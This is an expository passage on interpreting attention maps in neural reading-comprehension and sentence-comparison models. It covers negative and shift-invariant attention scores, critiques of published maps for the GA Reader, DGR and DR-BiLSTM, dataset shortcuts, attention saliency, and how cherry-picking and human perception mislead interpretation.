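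Long keys could brighten or darken whole columns. Lee checked key lengths in 5,888 heads from 16 language models. On average, the largest squared length in a head was only 1.5 times the mean squared length, which makes the longest key about 22% longer than a typical one. Uneven key lengths probably explain only a small part of the brightness of a column like the first one in the LLaMA head.

Small differences in vector length can still matter when two tokens have similar scores. In *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces*, Menary, Kaski and Freitas (2024) studied models trained to add numbers. When they changed vector lengths by up to 10%, heads that had focused on one token switched to another about 1% of the time.

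For a two-way reader such as DGR, a row-centred map shows only the attention from document to question. Centring each row removes the differences between row means, which the column softmax uses, so attention from question to document needs its own map, centred by column.

### Dropping the softmax to get signed explanations

Mylonas, Mollas and Tsoumakas (2022), in *An Attention Matrix for Every Decision*, treat negative scores as useful. They wanted to explain text classifiers' decisions by giving each token a number for its influence. Softmax weights are always positive, so they cannot separate words that support a label from words that count against it. Mylonas and colleagues therefore also tried the pre-softmax scores, hoping their signs would make this distinction.

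They tested BERT and a smaller version, DistilBERT, on seven datasets, including hate speech, film reviews and medical texts. The simplest method averages attention over all heads and layers, then takes the row for a special token at the start of the text, whose hidden state the classifier uses to choose a label. To evaluate an explanation, they replaced each token in turn with a marker for an unknown word and measured the change in the label's probability. The explanation gained credit if the probability fell when they replaced a token with a positive number, or rose when they replaced one with a negative number. Tokens with larger numbers counted for more.

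Without softmax, the simple method came last among ten methods for explaining BERT in all ten comparisons, while the same method with softmax had an average rank of 7.7. Mylonas and colleagues found that many of its explanations without softmax consisted entirely of negative numbers.

Shift invariance explains this failure. Suppose the special token's scores for three words are −1, −3 and −4. If we read these scores as an explanation, all three words would seem to count against the label. Adding 5 to each score gives 4, 2 and 1, so all three would seem to support it, although the classifier's output is the same. Changing the key biases would produce such a shift. Because a score's sign can be reversed without affecting the output, we cannot use it to determine which label a word supports.

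Such a shift does not change the order of the words, and a second evaluation is consistent with this. It used only the explanations' ranking of the words, which it compared with the words or sentences that people had marked as important. For BERT, the simple method had an average rank of 7.8 without softmax and 7.2 with it. For DistilBERT, both versions averaged 7.6.

With other ways of reading the matrix, raw scores do not preserve even the order of the attention weights. Mylonas and colleagues also tried the special token's column, which shows how much attention that token receives from every other token. Each cell in the column comes from a different row with its own arbitrary constant, so the raw scores in the column are not comparable. The team also tried multiplying matrices from different heads or layers, but two strongly negative raw scores have a large positive product.

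Their more elaborate method tries many combinations of heads, layers, rows and columns (784 for BERT) and keeps whichever scores best on the replacement test. A version that searches separately for each label performed well without the softmax, with an average rank of 1.9 for BERT against 1.7 with softmax, and it beat the softmax version in five of the ten comparisons. This is weaker support for signed scores than it appears, because the search picks signs that agree with the replacement test and the result is then graded on the same test. On the human-marked words, which the search did not use, the average rank was 5.4 without softmax and 3.6 with it. A good control would be to add random constants to the rows before searching. If the method did just as well, its good results without softmax would be due to the search rather than the signs.

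Centring the scores would remove the arbitrary constants, but a negative centred score would mean only that a word received relatively little attention. It would not show whether the word counted against a label, which is what Mylonas and colleagues wanted. To find that out, a researcher has to examine the effect on the output, for example by taking the derivative of the output with respect to the score.

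### Models that apply negative weights

Some models have no softmax between the scores and the weighted sum, or change the softmax output before using it, so their weights can be negative. The next table shows the results of applying four rules to the original Lamborghini scores and to the same scores minus 3.

| Rule | Weights for scores 2, 0, −1 | Weights for scores −1, −3, −4 |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.84, 0.11, 0.04 | 0.84, 0.11, 0.04 |
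| Score divided by the row's sum | 2, 0, −1 | 0.13, 0.38, 0.50 |
| Score times softmax | 1.69, 0, −0.04 | −0.84, −0.34, −0.17 |
| Rescaled score times softmax | 0.84, 0.04, 0 | 0.63, 0.03, 0 |

Only softmax gives the same weights for both rows. The second rule is a simple form of linear attention, a family of methods that avoid the exponential so that computing time grows in proportion to the text's length instead of its square. With weights of 2, 0 and −1, the weighted sum is 2 × (1, 0) + 0 × (−1, 2) − 1 × (0, −1), or (2, 1), so the model has subtracted the vector for "officials". In the other row, the sum of the scores is negative, so dividing by it reverses the order and gives the lowest score the largest weight.

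Many linear methods avoid such problems by first transforming the queries and keys so that they contain no negative numbers. *cosFormer* (2022) found that this worked better than allowing negative values, and suggested that it keeps irrelevant context out of the sum. *The Linear Attention Resurrection in Vision Transformer* (2025) reached the same conclusion with an image model.

Two later papers argue for negative weights. *FAAST* (2026) reports that ordinary linear attention classified images at close to chance, and that subtracting the average to create negative weights improved accuracy substantially. *ZeroS* (2026) subtracts an even share, 1 divided by the number of tokens, from each softmax weight, leaving positive and negative values that sum to zero. These results do not directly contradict the earlier ones, since the tasks and the sources of the negative values differ. In both newer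 methods a minus sign marks a token as below average, whereas in the earlier experiments the negative values came from the signs of the vectors' own components.

The third and fourth rules come from *Self-Adjust Softmax* (Zheng, Gao and colleagues, 2025), which aims to produce larger gradients during training. The plain version multiplies each softmax weight by its own score, so the weight is negative whenever the score is negative. On a collection of books, with texts of 512 tokens, a model trained this way reached a perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) of 38.07, against 38.29 for ordinary softmax. But Zheng and colleagues warn that negative weights can make attention hard to interpret, and their default version rescales the scores to between 0 and 1 before multiplying. It reached 37.57 on the same test. Someone plotting a model with "self-adjusting softmax"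 needs to know which version it uses, because only the plain one produces negative weights.

The *Differential Transformer* (2024) computes two softmax maps in each head and subtracts one from the other:

weights = softmax(first scores) − λ × softmax(second scores)

The model multiplies the second attention map by a learned number, λ, and subtracts the result from the first map. Suppose the first map gives three tokens 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the second gives them 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and λ is 0.8. The resulting weights are 0.44, 0.06 and −0.30, which sum to 1 − λ, or 0.2. Adding a constant to every score in either row still doesn't change these weights, because each row goes through its own softmax. The minus sign on the third weight is therefore meaningful, and the model subtracts 0.30 times that token's value vector.

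The differential transformer is designed to cancel attention to irrelevant text, much as noise-cancelling headphones subtract background sound. In a test that hid an answer at the end of a long context, it put 0.40 of its attention on the answer, compared with 0.09 for an ordinary transformer. Kong, Jang and Kwak (2025) trained their own version for *Understanding Differential Transformer Unchains Pretrained Self-Attentions*. They found that it gives negative weights to a substantial fraction of the context and, outside the lowest layers, has fewer weights near zero than an ordinary transformer, so it does not simply ignore irrelevant words. One example uses sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". Their model gives the irrelevant name a negative weight, while an ordinary transformer gives it a high positive one.

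Kong and colleagues draw negative weights in blue and positive ones in red, so a blue cell on their map marks a token whose value vector the model subtracts. Lee uses the same colours for low and high centred scores, so a blue cell on Lee's map marks a token whose value vector the model still adds, but with a small weight. A token with a negative weight need not count against the answer, because subtracting a value vector that would have lowered the answer's probability can raise that probability.

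## What have published maps of reader models been said to show?

Papers that introduce a new reader often include a few attention maps and comment on what they show. The papers on the GA Reader, DGR and DR-BiLSTM together map more than forty examples, and all three treat the maps as evidence of how the model reaches its answers. They also report accuracy with parts of the model removed, which gives some idea of how much the mechanism shown in the maps contributes.

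### Timothy Geithner and the G20 summit

The GA Reader's best-known map is for a question in which an unnamed person says that US president Barack Obama will push for higher financial regulatory standards at a G20 summit in London. The document is mostly about Taro Aso, then prime minister of Japan, who also wants tighter supervision of finance. Only its last sentence mentions Timothy Geithner, the US treasury secretary, who has said that Obama would discuss "new global financial regulatory standards" at the summit. The question comes from the Who Did What dataset, which Onishi, Wang and colleagues (2016) describe in *Who did What*. They exclude anyone named in the question from the candidate answers, so the model only had to choose between Geithner and Aso.

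Dhingra and colleagues report that Geithner has high weights on "financial regulatory standards" in layer 1 and on "us president" in layer 2. Aso has high weights on only one of the two phrases, which they say is why Aso gets a lower score in the final layer. They conclude from this map and eight others that different layers pick out different clues, which the reader then combines.

The panels show the weights, but the "hence" is an inference. Attention changes direction between the middle panel and the last, so the three panels don't all show the same quantity. The early weights select a vector that multiplies the candidate's hidden state, rather than adding to the candidate's score. In the GA Reader, every component of that vector lies between −1 and 1. Suppose a candidate with the hidden state (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) gives nearly all its weight to "president", which has the state (0.9, 0.1, −0.8).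 The product is about (0.45, 0.05, −0.40). The first component barely changes, the second falls almost to zero and the third changes sign. A dark cell at "us president" may therefore mark information that the layer suppresses.

Another conjecture is that the hidden state at "Geithner" may match parts of the question only because the same words occur near the name in the document. A recurrent network mixes nearby words into the hidden state at a name. "President" comes three words after "Geithner", "us" comes three words before "Timothy", and "financial regulatory standards" appears later in the same sentence. In the question, "us president" describes Obama and not the missing speaker, so it is an odd clue to the speaker's identity.

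Wang, Onishi and colleagues (2016), in *Emergent Predication Structure in Hidden State Vectors of Neural Readers*, found that hidden states carry this kind of context. They studied the Stanford Reader, a related model that learns a vector for each candidate. On CNN questions, the dot product of a candidate's vector with the document's hidden states averaged 10.66 at that candidate's name, 2.32 one word to either side, and −0.57 where the name was absent. The question's vector had almost no similarity to the candidates' own vectors (an average cosine of −0.03), but some to the hidden states at candidates' names (0.22). They infer that a hidden state represents both whom the text is about and what is said about them, and that the question's vector matches the second part. This fits either interpretation of the Geithner map, because the second part could be a statement the model has assembled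 or just a blend of neighbouring words.

Even if the layers find different clues, the question may not require combining them. In another of the nine examples, the French tennis player Michael Llodra beats "his compatriot and doubles partner". Julien Benneteau is the only one of the three other players in the document who is French, and also the only one who is Llodra's partner, so either clue is enough to identify him.

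### What the GA Reader's accuracy adds

Dhingra and colleagues support their account with the model's accuracy on Who Did What at different depths.

| Number of layers | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 57% |
| 2 | 65.6% |
| 3 | 68.0% |
| 4 | 68.2% |

The largest step, from one layer to two, is not a clean comparison because the one-layer figure comes from earlier work, in which Onishi and colleagues tested the model of Kadlec and colleagues. On the same benchmark, an early GA Reader with several layers also scored 57%.

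The later GA Reader improved on that early version in three ways. It gave each document token its own attention over the question, built word vectors partly from spelling, and started from GloVe vectors, which other researchers had trained on about six billion words. Removing these one at a time from the three-layer model lowered its accuracy from 68.0% to 65.0%, 66.9% and 62.5% respectively. If the losses added up, removing all three would leave 58.4%, close to the early version's 57%. Much of the apparent gain from a second layer could therefore come from better word vectors. The step from two layers to three is better evidence. It adds 2.4 points, or about 240 of the 10,000 test questions, while the fourth layer adds only about 20 questions.

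The drop from 68.0% to 65.0% is the most relevant to the maps because it comes from removing the weights that the early panels show. Without them, every document token gets the same question vector. The weights evidently help the model on average, but the drop doesn't establish that they do so by collecting clues in the way the Geithner example suggests.

Another experiment by Dhingra and colleagues fits the rival reading fairly well. They gave the model an extra input marking which document words also occur in the question, and accuracy rose from 68.0% to 71.2%. With this input and the full training set, a version without gates did about as well as the GA Reader, and with less training data it did better. If the marker can replace the gates, much of what the gates do on this dataset may be detecting shared words. On the larger CNN dataset, however, the gates still gave a significant improvement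 when used with the marker.

### Sharper maps, five more right answers

Ghaeini and colleagues drew maps of DGR above maps of the GA Reader for nine questions from the Children's Book Test (CBT). Each CBT question gives 20 consecutive sentences from a children's book, removes a word from the 21st, and offers ten candidates. The nine come from CBT-NE, the part of the test in which the missing word is meant to be a name. (Software picked out the names, which may be why two of the nine answers are "right" and "first".)

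The paper describes the GA Reader's attention as more uniform and DGR's as "more focused", and says that DGR's layers "examine different hypotheses". The claim about focus would be easy to test, for example by measuring the share of attention that goes to each row's top word, averaged over all 2,500 test questions. Nine pairs of pictures are weaker evidence, especially without a stated colour scale. The maps can't support the claim about hypotheses. A hypothesis would presumably be an answer that the model ranks highest for a while, but the early panels show which question words a candidate attends to, not which candidate ranks highest.

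On the CBT-NE development set, DGR answered 77.90% of questions correctly and the GA Reader 77.65%, a difference of five questions out of 2,000. DGR's advantage was 0.17 and 0.10 points on the two versions of Who Did What, and 0.80 points on the common-noun part of CBT.

Ghaeini and colleagues also tested intermediate versions. One of them reads the question without any influence from the document, as the GA Reader does, but starts each pass over the question from the final state of the previous pass. It scored 77.85%, one question short of the full model. Letting the document change how the model reads the question, which is DGR's distinctive idea, therefore added almost no accuracy here beyond what the simpler change achieved. On the test set, DGR's lead over the GA Reader was somewhat larger, 75.4% to 74.9%, and Ghaeini and colleagues report it as statistically significant. This lead is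 some evidence that DGR is slightly better, but not that sharper attention is the cause.

An appendix describes a rule that answers some CBT-NE questions without a neural network. If the word beside the blank is capitalised, the rule finds that word elsewhere in the document and collects the words next to it on the side where the blank would be. If only one of these is a candidate, the rule picks it. One question begins "If Jimmy ____ had n't ambled", and the story keeps mentioning Jimmy Skunk, so the answer is "Skunk". The rule answers 18.36% of the test set correctly and only 0.12% incorrectly. On the development set it answers 29.65%. All versions of DGR also do very well on these questions.

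A reader model can answer perhaps a fifth of the test questions by predicting which word usually follows another, such as "Jimmy". A map of such a question would still have dark and light cells in every layer, and someone looking for hypotheses could probably find them.

### Before and after the spell-checker

*DR-BiLSTM* (Ghaeini, Hasan and colleagues, 2018), which also has Reza Ghaeini as lead author, presents a model for a different task. Given two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, the model predicts whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither.

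In their main example, the premise describes a male in a blue jacket who "decides to lay the grass", and the hypothesis describes a guy in yellow rolling on the grass. The correct label is contradiction. The map shows high scores linking "Male" with "guy", and "decides" and "lay" with "rolling". They write that this attention "leads the model to correctly classify" the pair.

A person explaining the contradiction might well mention blue and yellow, which are not among the links the paper lists. The link between "Male" and "guy" would be just as natural if the two sentences agreed. Attention in this model only pairs up words. A later step takes the difference and the product of each word's vector and the vector that attention assembled for it from the other sentence. Removing both comparisons lowered development accuracy from 88.69% to 87.96%, the largest drop in the paper's tests. Removing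 the feature the model is named after, reading each sentence in light of the other, lowered it to 88.20%. The comparison step therefore matters a good deal, but the map doesn't show it.

The paper also has six pairs of raw-score maps, drawn before and after a spell-checker corrected a sentence. One of the original sentences is "Two daschunds play with a red ball". DR-BiLSTM has a vector for "dachshunds" but not for "daschunds", which it treats as an unknown word. In all six pairs, the model gave the wrong label before the correction and the right one after it. Ghaeini and colleagues conclude that correcting the word leads to "correct attentions".

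This is stronger evidence than a single map, because something actually changed and the answer changed with it. But the spelling correction alters the vector for the word and, through the recurrent networks, the hidden states around it. Those altered states affect the attention scores, and they also go directly into the comparison step. The answer could have improved mainly by the direct route, with the new map as a side effect. It would help to see maps for corrections that left a wrong answer wrong. If the attention looked just as much better in those cases, it would be hard to credit it with the six successes. (The spell-checker wasn't always right either. It changed "Two kiled men hold bagpipes" to "killed", when the men were surely wearing kilts.)

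Four more maps compare DR-BiLSTM with ESIM, the earlier sentence-comparison model, on sentences with negations or quantifiers such as "few". ESIM's attention looks fairly even, while DR-BiLSTM's is concentrated on particular words. DR-BiLSTM is right and ESIM is wrong in all four cases, so we cannot tell from these examples whether even attention causes errors. ESIM is slightly more accurate than DR-BiLSTM on some other kinds of pair, including those with a long sentence (92.2% against 91.3%). Maps of pairs that only ESIM got right would be a useful check, because if its attention is just as even there, evenness is not what causes the errors.

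The last 18 maps are better designed. They pair each of six premises with one hypothesis for every label, so we can see how attention changes when only the hypothesis changes. But the model classified all 18 pairs correctly, and without failures for comparison, we can't tell whether the patterns in these maps are related to getting the answer right.

### How much reading do the datasets require?

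An attention map can look like a record of careful reading even when the task requires very little of it. Chen, Bolton and Manning (2016), in *A Thorough Examination of the CNN/Daily Mail Reading Comprehension Task*, checked 100 CNN questions by hand. In 13, the words around the blank also appeared around the answer in the document. Another 41 paraphrased a single sentence in the document, and 19 gave partial clues such as a shared word. Only 2 required more than one sentence. They judged the remaining 25 unanswerable or very hard, often because the software that replaced names with markers had confused two people or things.

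They also built a classifier from eight kinds of simple feature, such as how often a candidate occurs and whether its neighbouring words match those around the blank. It reached 67.9% accuracy, against 63.0% for the Attentive Reader of Hermann and colleagues. Their own neural network reached 73.6%, mainly because it recognised paraphrases better. So on CNN, a map linking a candidate to several question words most likely shows the model matching the question to one sentence.

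Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, tested the GA Reader itself. They replaced the document with gibberish that had the candidate answers scattered through it. In a separate test, they kept the document and gave the model a random question.

| Dataset | Question and document | Question only | Document only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who Did What | 67.0% | 41.8% | 52.2% |
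| CBT, names | 74.9% | 50.6% | 40.8% |
| CBT, common nouns | 70.7% | 54.0% | 36.7% |
| CNN | 77.8% | 25.6% | 38.3% |

Guessing would get about 10% on CBT and 32% on Who Did What, the source of the Geithner question. A GA Reader given the wrong question still gets 52.2% on Who Did What. It also produces a full set of attention weights over the question's words, although they have nothing to do with the document. Kaushik and Lipton suspect that the model has memorised facts about particular people. Hermann and colleagues tried to prevent this in the CNN dataset by scrambling the names.

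On CBT-NE, the source of the DGR maps, the GA Reader answers half the questions without the story. Kaushik and Lipton also found that a different model did as well on CBT-NE with only the story's last sentence as with all twenty. That model scored under 23% either way, so this is weak evidence about the GA Reader.

The full GA Reader does use the question. Having the right one raises its score by about 15 points on Who Did What and nearly 40 on CNN. Some datasets leave far less room for shortcuts. On SQuAD, where the answer can be any phrase in a paragraph, QANet's F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, fell from 79.1 to 4.0 with only the question and 14.8 with only the paragraph.

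### Questions meant to take several steps

The claim that the GA Reader finds one clue in layer 1 and another in layer 2 would be more convincing on questions that can't be answered in one step. WikiHop and HotpotQA are two large datasets of such questions. A typical HotpotQA question asks for the former name of the animal that a certain nature reserve protects. One paragraph says that the reserve protects bonobos, and another says that people used to call the bonobo the pygmy chimpanzee.

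Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, point out that only one of the ten paragraphs supplied with this question is about an animal, so a model can answer it without using the information about the reserve. They trained a version of BERT that reads each paragraph separately and cannot combine information from two of them. It scored 67.1 F1, while the best systems at the time scored just under 70. People scored 87.4 with all ten paragraphs and 82.1 when one of the two necessary paragraphs was missing. Only 27 of 100 questions that were supposed to require a linking fact actually did.

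Making the wrong paragraphs harder to rule out lowered the model's score to 46.8, but it recovered to 60.1 after training on similar material. Questions that compare two things were a better test, and the model scored close to chance on those that clearly needed both facts.

Chen and Durrett (2019), in *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, scored each sentence separately and checked whether the top one contained the answer. Their better model succeeded on 66.1% of WikiHop questions and 57.2% of HotpotQA questions, compared with about 6% for a random choice. A model given no document answered 59.7% of WikiHop questions correctly, a higher score than that of one published multi-hop system.

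A model might still reason through every step when a shortcut exists, so later work tested the models more directly. Tang, Ng and Tung (2020) split HotpotQA questions into their steps and found that several leading models failed many of the steps in questions they had answered correctly. *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?* (2020) proposes running a model twice, leaving out a different one of the two necessary facts each time. If a trivial combination of the two outputs, such as taking the higher-scoring answer, is correct, the model did not need to connect the facts.

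Current language models raise the same problem. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) asked models which country hosted the Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born, among other sentence-completion questions, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* The models had to answer from memory without first writing down the year. A model may instead answer by associating Johansson with the United States, and the researchers estimated that 85% of the questions in an earlier dataset allowed such shortcuts. They built a new set of 7,232 questions in which the starting name and the answer never occurred together in 4.8 billion documents.

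When the unstated link was a country, the best models of the time correctly answered about 80% of the questions for which they knew both facts, compared with about 5% when it was a year. The 80% figure rests on few questions, since only 166 have a country as the link. But Yang and colleagues found signs of the linking fact inside the models more often for the kinds of question that the models answered well, which suggests that some of the success came from real two-step recall. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of such work, however, cites a finding that performance fell almost threefold after researchers removed direct shortcuts.

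Results are better for models that read documents and reason in writing before they answer. *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA* (2026) tested five language models, partly on MuSiQue, a dataset whose harder questions reduce shortcuts, according to *Hop, Skip, and Overthink* (2025). Accuracy fell to the level of the necessary fact in the least visible position. The models were probably using that fact, because accuracy would not have fallen this way if they could bypass it. Models that reasoned in writing did as well with many irrelevant documents as with only the necessary ones. Their reasoning steps are spread over many words of output, so a map of the layers at the final answer would miss most of them.

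Newer datasets also record the individual steps. *Omanic* (2026) has 967 four-step questions with a checked answer for each step. A researcher who thinks a certain layer handles the second step can at least first check whether the model can answer that step separately.

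## What can a map of a single example establish?

A single map is good evidence that something happened inside one model on one input, but captions are usually written as if it showed more. *Interpreting Recurrent and Attention-Based Neural Models* (Ghaeini, Fern and Tadepalli, 2018) showed that this gap can be large, and it counts Ghaeini's own DR-BiLSTM maps among those that explain little about a model's decisions.

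### Three verdicts, similar maps

ESIM, a sentence-comparison model, compares the premise "A kid is playing in the garden" with three hypotheses: the kid is taking a nap in the garden, the kid is having fun there with her family, and the kid is having fun there. It correctly answers that the premise contradicts the first hypothesis, leaves the second open and implies the third. Yet the three attention maps look much the same, with "kid" matched to "kid" in each, for example. The maps show which words the model paired, but not how it used those pairs to reach its answers.

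A second test compares two versions of ESIM, with 50 and 300 dimensions. The hypothesis is "A man ordered a book". In one premise John orders a book from Amazon, and in the other Mary does. The smaller model treats both cases as undecided. The larger one correctly predicts that the premise about John implies the hypothesis and the one about Mary contradicts it. The maps again look alike, including at the cells that link "John" and "Mary" to "man".

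### Attention saliency

The remedy that Ghaeini and colleagues propose is to plot how much each attention score matters to the decision. Write S for the model's score for the verdict it chose, and eᵢⱼ for the raw attention score between word i of the premise and word j of the hypothesis. The attention saliency of that pair is

|∂S/∂eᵢⱼ|

which is the rate at which S changes when eᵢⱼ changes slightly, with any minus sign removed.

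It helps to work this out for a single softmax. Take one row, with scores eⱼ and weights αⱼ, and let gⱼ be the rate at which S changes with the weight αⱼ. Raising one score raises its own weight and lowers all the others in the row:

∂αⱼ/∂eⱼ = αⱼ(1 − αⱼ)

∂αₖ/∂eⱼ = −αₖαⱼ, for every other position k

The chain rule multiplies each of these changes by the matching g and adds them up:

∂S/∂eⱼ = αⱼgⱼ − αⱼ Σₖ αₖgₖ = αⱼ(gⱼ − ḡ), where ḡ = Σₖ αₖgₖ

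So the derivative is the weight times the difference between that position's gradient and the row's weighted average. The next table applies this to the weights for "Lamborghini" from the first example, using invented gradients whose weighted average is 1.10.

| Question token | Weight | Gradient g | g − ḡ | Derivative | Attention saliency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| control | 0.844 | 1 | −0.10 | −0.09 | 0.09 |
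| driver | 0.114 | 3 | 1.90 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| officials | 0.042 | −2 | −3.10 | −0.13 | 0.13 |

"Control" has by far the largest weight and the smallest saliency. Its own gradient is positive, but increasing attention to "control" takes some away from "driver", which helps the answer more, so the net effect is slightly negative. The derivatives in the row must add up to zero because adding the same constant to all the scores leaves the weights unchanged.

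Taking the absolute value removes the sign. In the last column "driver" and "officials" both look important, although a higher score for "driver" would support the answer and a higher score for "officials" would count against it. Mylonas and colleagues hoped to find this distinction in raw scores, and the signed derivative does show it, at least for small changes. In ESIM each score feeds a row softmax and a column softmax, so the derivative is the sum of two terms, one through each softmax. If the terms have opposite signs they can cancel, and the cell looks unimportant even though the score affects the answer through both softmaxes.

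For the three garden sentences, the saliency maps differ clearly.

| Hypothesis | Verdict | Most salient links |
|---|---|---|
| taking a nap in the garden | contradiction | "is playing" with "taking a nap"; the garden in both sentences |
| having fun with her family | undecided | "kid" with "her family" |
| having fun in the garden | implied | "kid is playing" with "is having fun" |

In the John and Mary test, the smaller model's saliency is mostly on "ordered", while the larger model's is on the links between the names and "man". The two models seem to have similar scores for those links but to use them differently.

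This improves on plotting weights because the numbers now relate to the decision, but a derivative only describes the effect of a small change. The two tokens in the earlier example, with scores of 8 and 0, have weights of 0.9997 and 0.0003. The formula gives each a saliency of about 0.0003 times the difference between their gradients, so both cells would look blank even if blocking the first token would reverse the answer.

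The examples are also few and hand-picked. The appendix adds five more sentence pairs about counting and dates, and the model got all of them right. The main argument for the saliency maps is that the highlighted links make sense to a person, which makes them plausible in Jacovi and Goldberg's terms. But one link makes no obvious sense. Both sentences place the kid in the garden, yet that match is among the most salient for "contradiction".

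Wahba, Iyengar and colleagues (2026) do more to test the idea in *WISH*, a method for explaining the words a model produces when it describes an image. They use the same expression, weight times centred gradient, but keep the sign and use it to estimate which heads would lower a word's score most if they could no longer attend to the image. When they blocked heads in six models, the heads picked this way affected the word more than heads picked by five other criteria.

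### What follows from one map

A correctly extracted map of a single example establishes that the pattern occurred in that example. One map is enough to show that Geithner's row had a high weight on "us president" in layer 2 when the GA Reader answered the question about the G20 summit.

One example can also refute a universal claim. A single map is enough to refute the claim that the brightest cell in the GA Reader's last layer always belongs to the answer, if the brightest cell in that map belongs to a losing candidate. The garden sentences refute the claim that different verdicts always come with visibly different attention.

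A single map can prove that code has a bug, as the Llama 2 map with weight on later tokens did. It can also suggest a hypothesis to test, as the link between the two occurrences of "green" did for Liu and colleagues.

However clear it is, the Geithner map can't show how often the GA Reader divides two phrases between two layers. The model might do so on most questions or only a handful, and a copy trained from a different random start might never do it.

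The map also does not show that the pattern caused the answer. The two versions of ESIM have similar-looking maps for Mary and "man" but reach different answers, so the visible pattern is not enough to produce the correct one. The deciding difference lies either in detail too fine to see in the maps or in what happens after the attention step.

It is tempting to add that the model would have failed had it attended elsewhere. But the GA Reader often finds the right name on Who Did What even when it reads the wrong question, so it may well have picked Geithner with quite different weights, or with an even spread over every word. In a simpler task, checking whether brackets balance, there is a proof that a transformer can succeed with completely uniform attention, which Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) cite in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*

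The hardest claim to support is the verbal label for what the model is doing. "Combining clues" and "matching nearby words" both fit the Geithner map exactly, so the map isn't evidence for one over the other.

### Which examples reach the page

An author who draws a few hundred maps might print only five. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, warn that picking examples by eye leads to cherry-picking, intentional or not. They add that a vivid picture can produce a strong feeling of understanding even when it misrepresents the model. Researchers often assume that the printed example is typical and seldom check.

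The most common filter is to show only correct answers. This can mislead readers because maps of wrong answers may not look obviously worse. In *Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions*, Ray, Cogswell and colleagues (2021) studied a model that answers questions about images. They compared its attention with records of where people looked when answering the same questions. The average rank correlation was 0.32 when the model was right and 0.31 when it was wrong. In one example, the model is asked what kind of truck a picture shows. It attends to the truck but answers "pickup" instead of "dump".

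An author who prints three correct answers with sensible attention maps could also have printed three wrong answers with equally sensible maps. Readers who see only the correct answers will naturally attribute the model's success to its attention.

Authors also favour maps with a few dark cells over grey ones, because there is more to say about them. But *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that in models that process both images and text, the sharpness of an attention map is statistically unrelated to whether the answer is correct. That is a reason for caution about the nine pairs of maps in which DGR looks "more focused" than the GA Reader.

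### Patterns that change with the dataset

Even a careful search through many examples can mislead if the examples all come from one source. The best-known case concerns single neurons, but the same reasoning applies to attention weights. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in BERT's last layer. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the question-and-answer site Quora were questions about the meaning of songs, including one by Johnny Cash. Someone who saw only these sentences would conclude that the neuron detects song titles.

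The same neuron's top sentences from Wikipedia were about historical events and began with dates. Its top sentences from a collection of novels described people pulling documents, business cards and walkie-talkies out of things.

To see how general this was, annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top-activating or random. Both annotators saw a pattern in 80% of the top-activating sets for neurons and in 14% of the sets of random sentences. On average, a neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across four datasets. Random directions in the model's vector space, which correspond to no neuron, produced patterns about as often as neurons did (82%).

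Part of the explanation is that BERT places similar sentences close together, and each dataset occupies its own region. The ten sentences furthest along any direction are therefore likely to be neighbours with something in common. The annotators may also have imagined some of the patterns. One annotator found 23 patterns in 40 sets, while another found 40 patterns in 25 sets.

Bolukbasi and colleagues also counted how often a word became steadily more or less common as a neuron's activation rose. This held for 23 to 30% of neuron–word pairs within any one dataset, but for only 1.9% in all four. So some meanings are consistent across datasets, but most that look consistent in one dataset are specific to that dataset.

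A simple description of attention can be similarly misleading. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to predict closing brackets. In the second layer, each position attends almost entirely to the most recent bracket still open, which would be a natural caption for the map. The researchers simplified the model to fit that caption by forcing all the attention onto the single highest-scoring position. The altered model matched the original well on familiar data and on new bracket structures. When brackets were nested more deeply than in training, the match was worse and the altered model did slightly better, so a reader who relied on the caption would have overestimated how well the original handled deeper nesting.

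They also compressed the query and key vectors, as researchers often do to make a plot readable. Four dimensions reproduced nearly all the predictions on familiar structures, but not on new ones. *Position* (2026), which argues for studying models throughout training, calls this general problem an illusion of understanding that arises when researchers check an explanation only on the kind of data that produced it. For a reader model, an obvious precaution is to look for the Geithner pattern in CNN questions as well as in Who Did What.

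### What people see in a heatmap

Viewers can misread a map even when it is correct and typical. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, showed 50 crowdworkers sentences with coloured words and asked how important one of the words was to the model. The colours were random, so nothing about a word except its shade should have affected the 7,500 ratings. Yet people rated short words as less important than their colour implied, and words in short sentences as more important. Capital letters, grammatical role and emotional tone also affected the ratings.

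The colour of neighbouring words also affects how important a word seems. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up study with 100 people and sentences from Wikipedia, found the effect of word length again. When the colours were random, a dark word could make the next word seem more important if the two formed a phrase, as in "New York", but made it seem less important if they were unrelated. Some effects changed direction when the colours came from a real explanation method, so there is no simple correction. A viewer of the Geithner map may read "financial regulatory standards" as a single dark block for reasons that have little to do with the three weights.

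Replacing colours with bar charts removed the effect of word length in the 2022 study, but participants in a later study found bars less helpful. In *User Perception of Attention Visualizations* (Carvallo, Parra and colleagues, 2025), five medical experts each classified 200 research articles with the help of a transformer's attention weights. For systematic reviews, they rated coloured backgrounds 2.58 out of 5 for helpfulness and bars 1.75. No version of the highlighting scored much above 3, while the model's probability for its answer scored above 4. The study was small, and it measured how helpful the experts found the display, not whether it improved their decisions.

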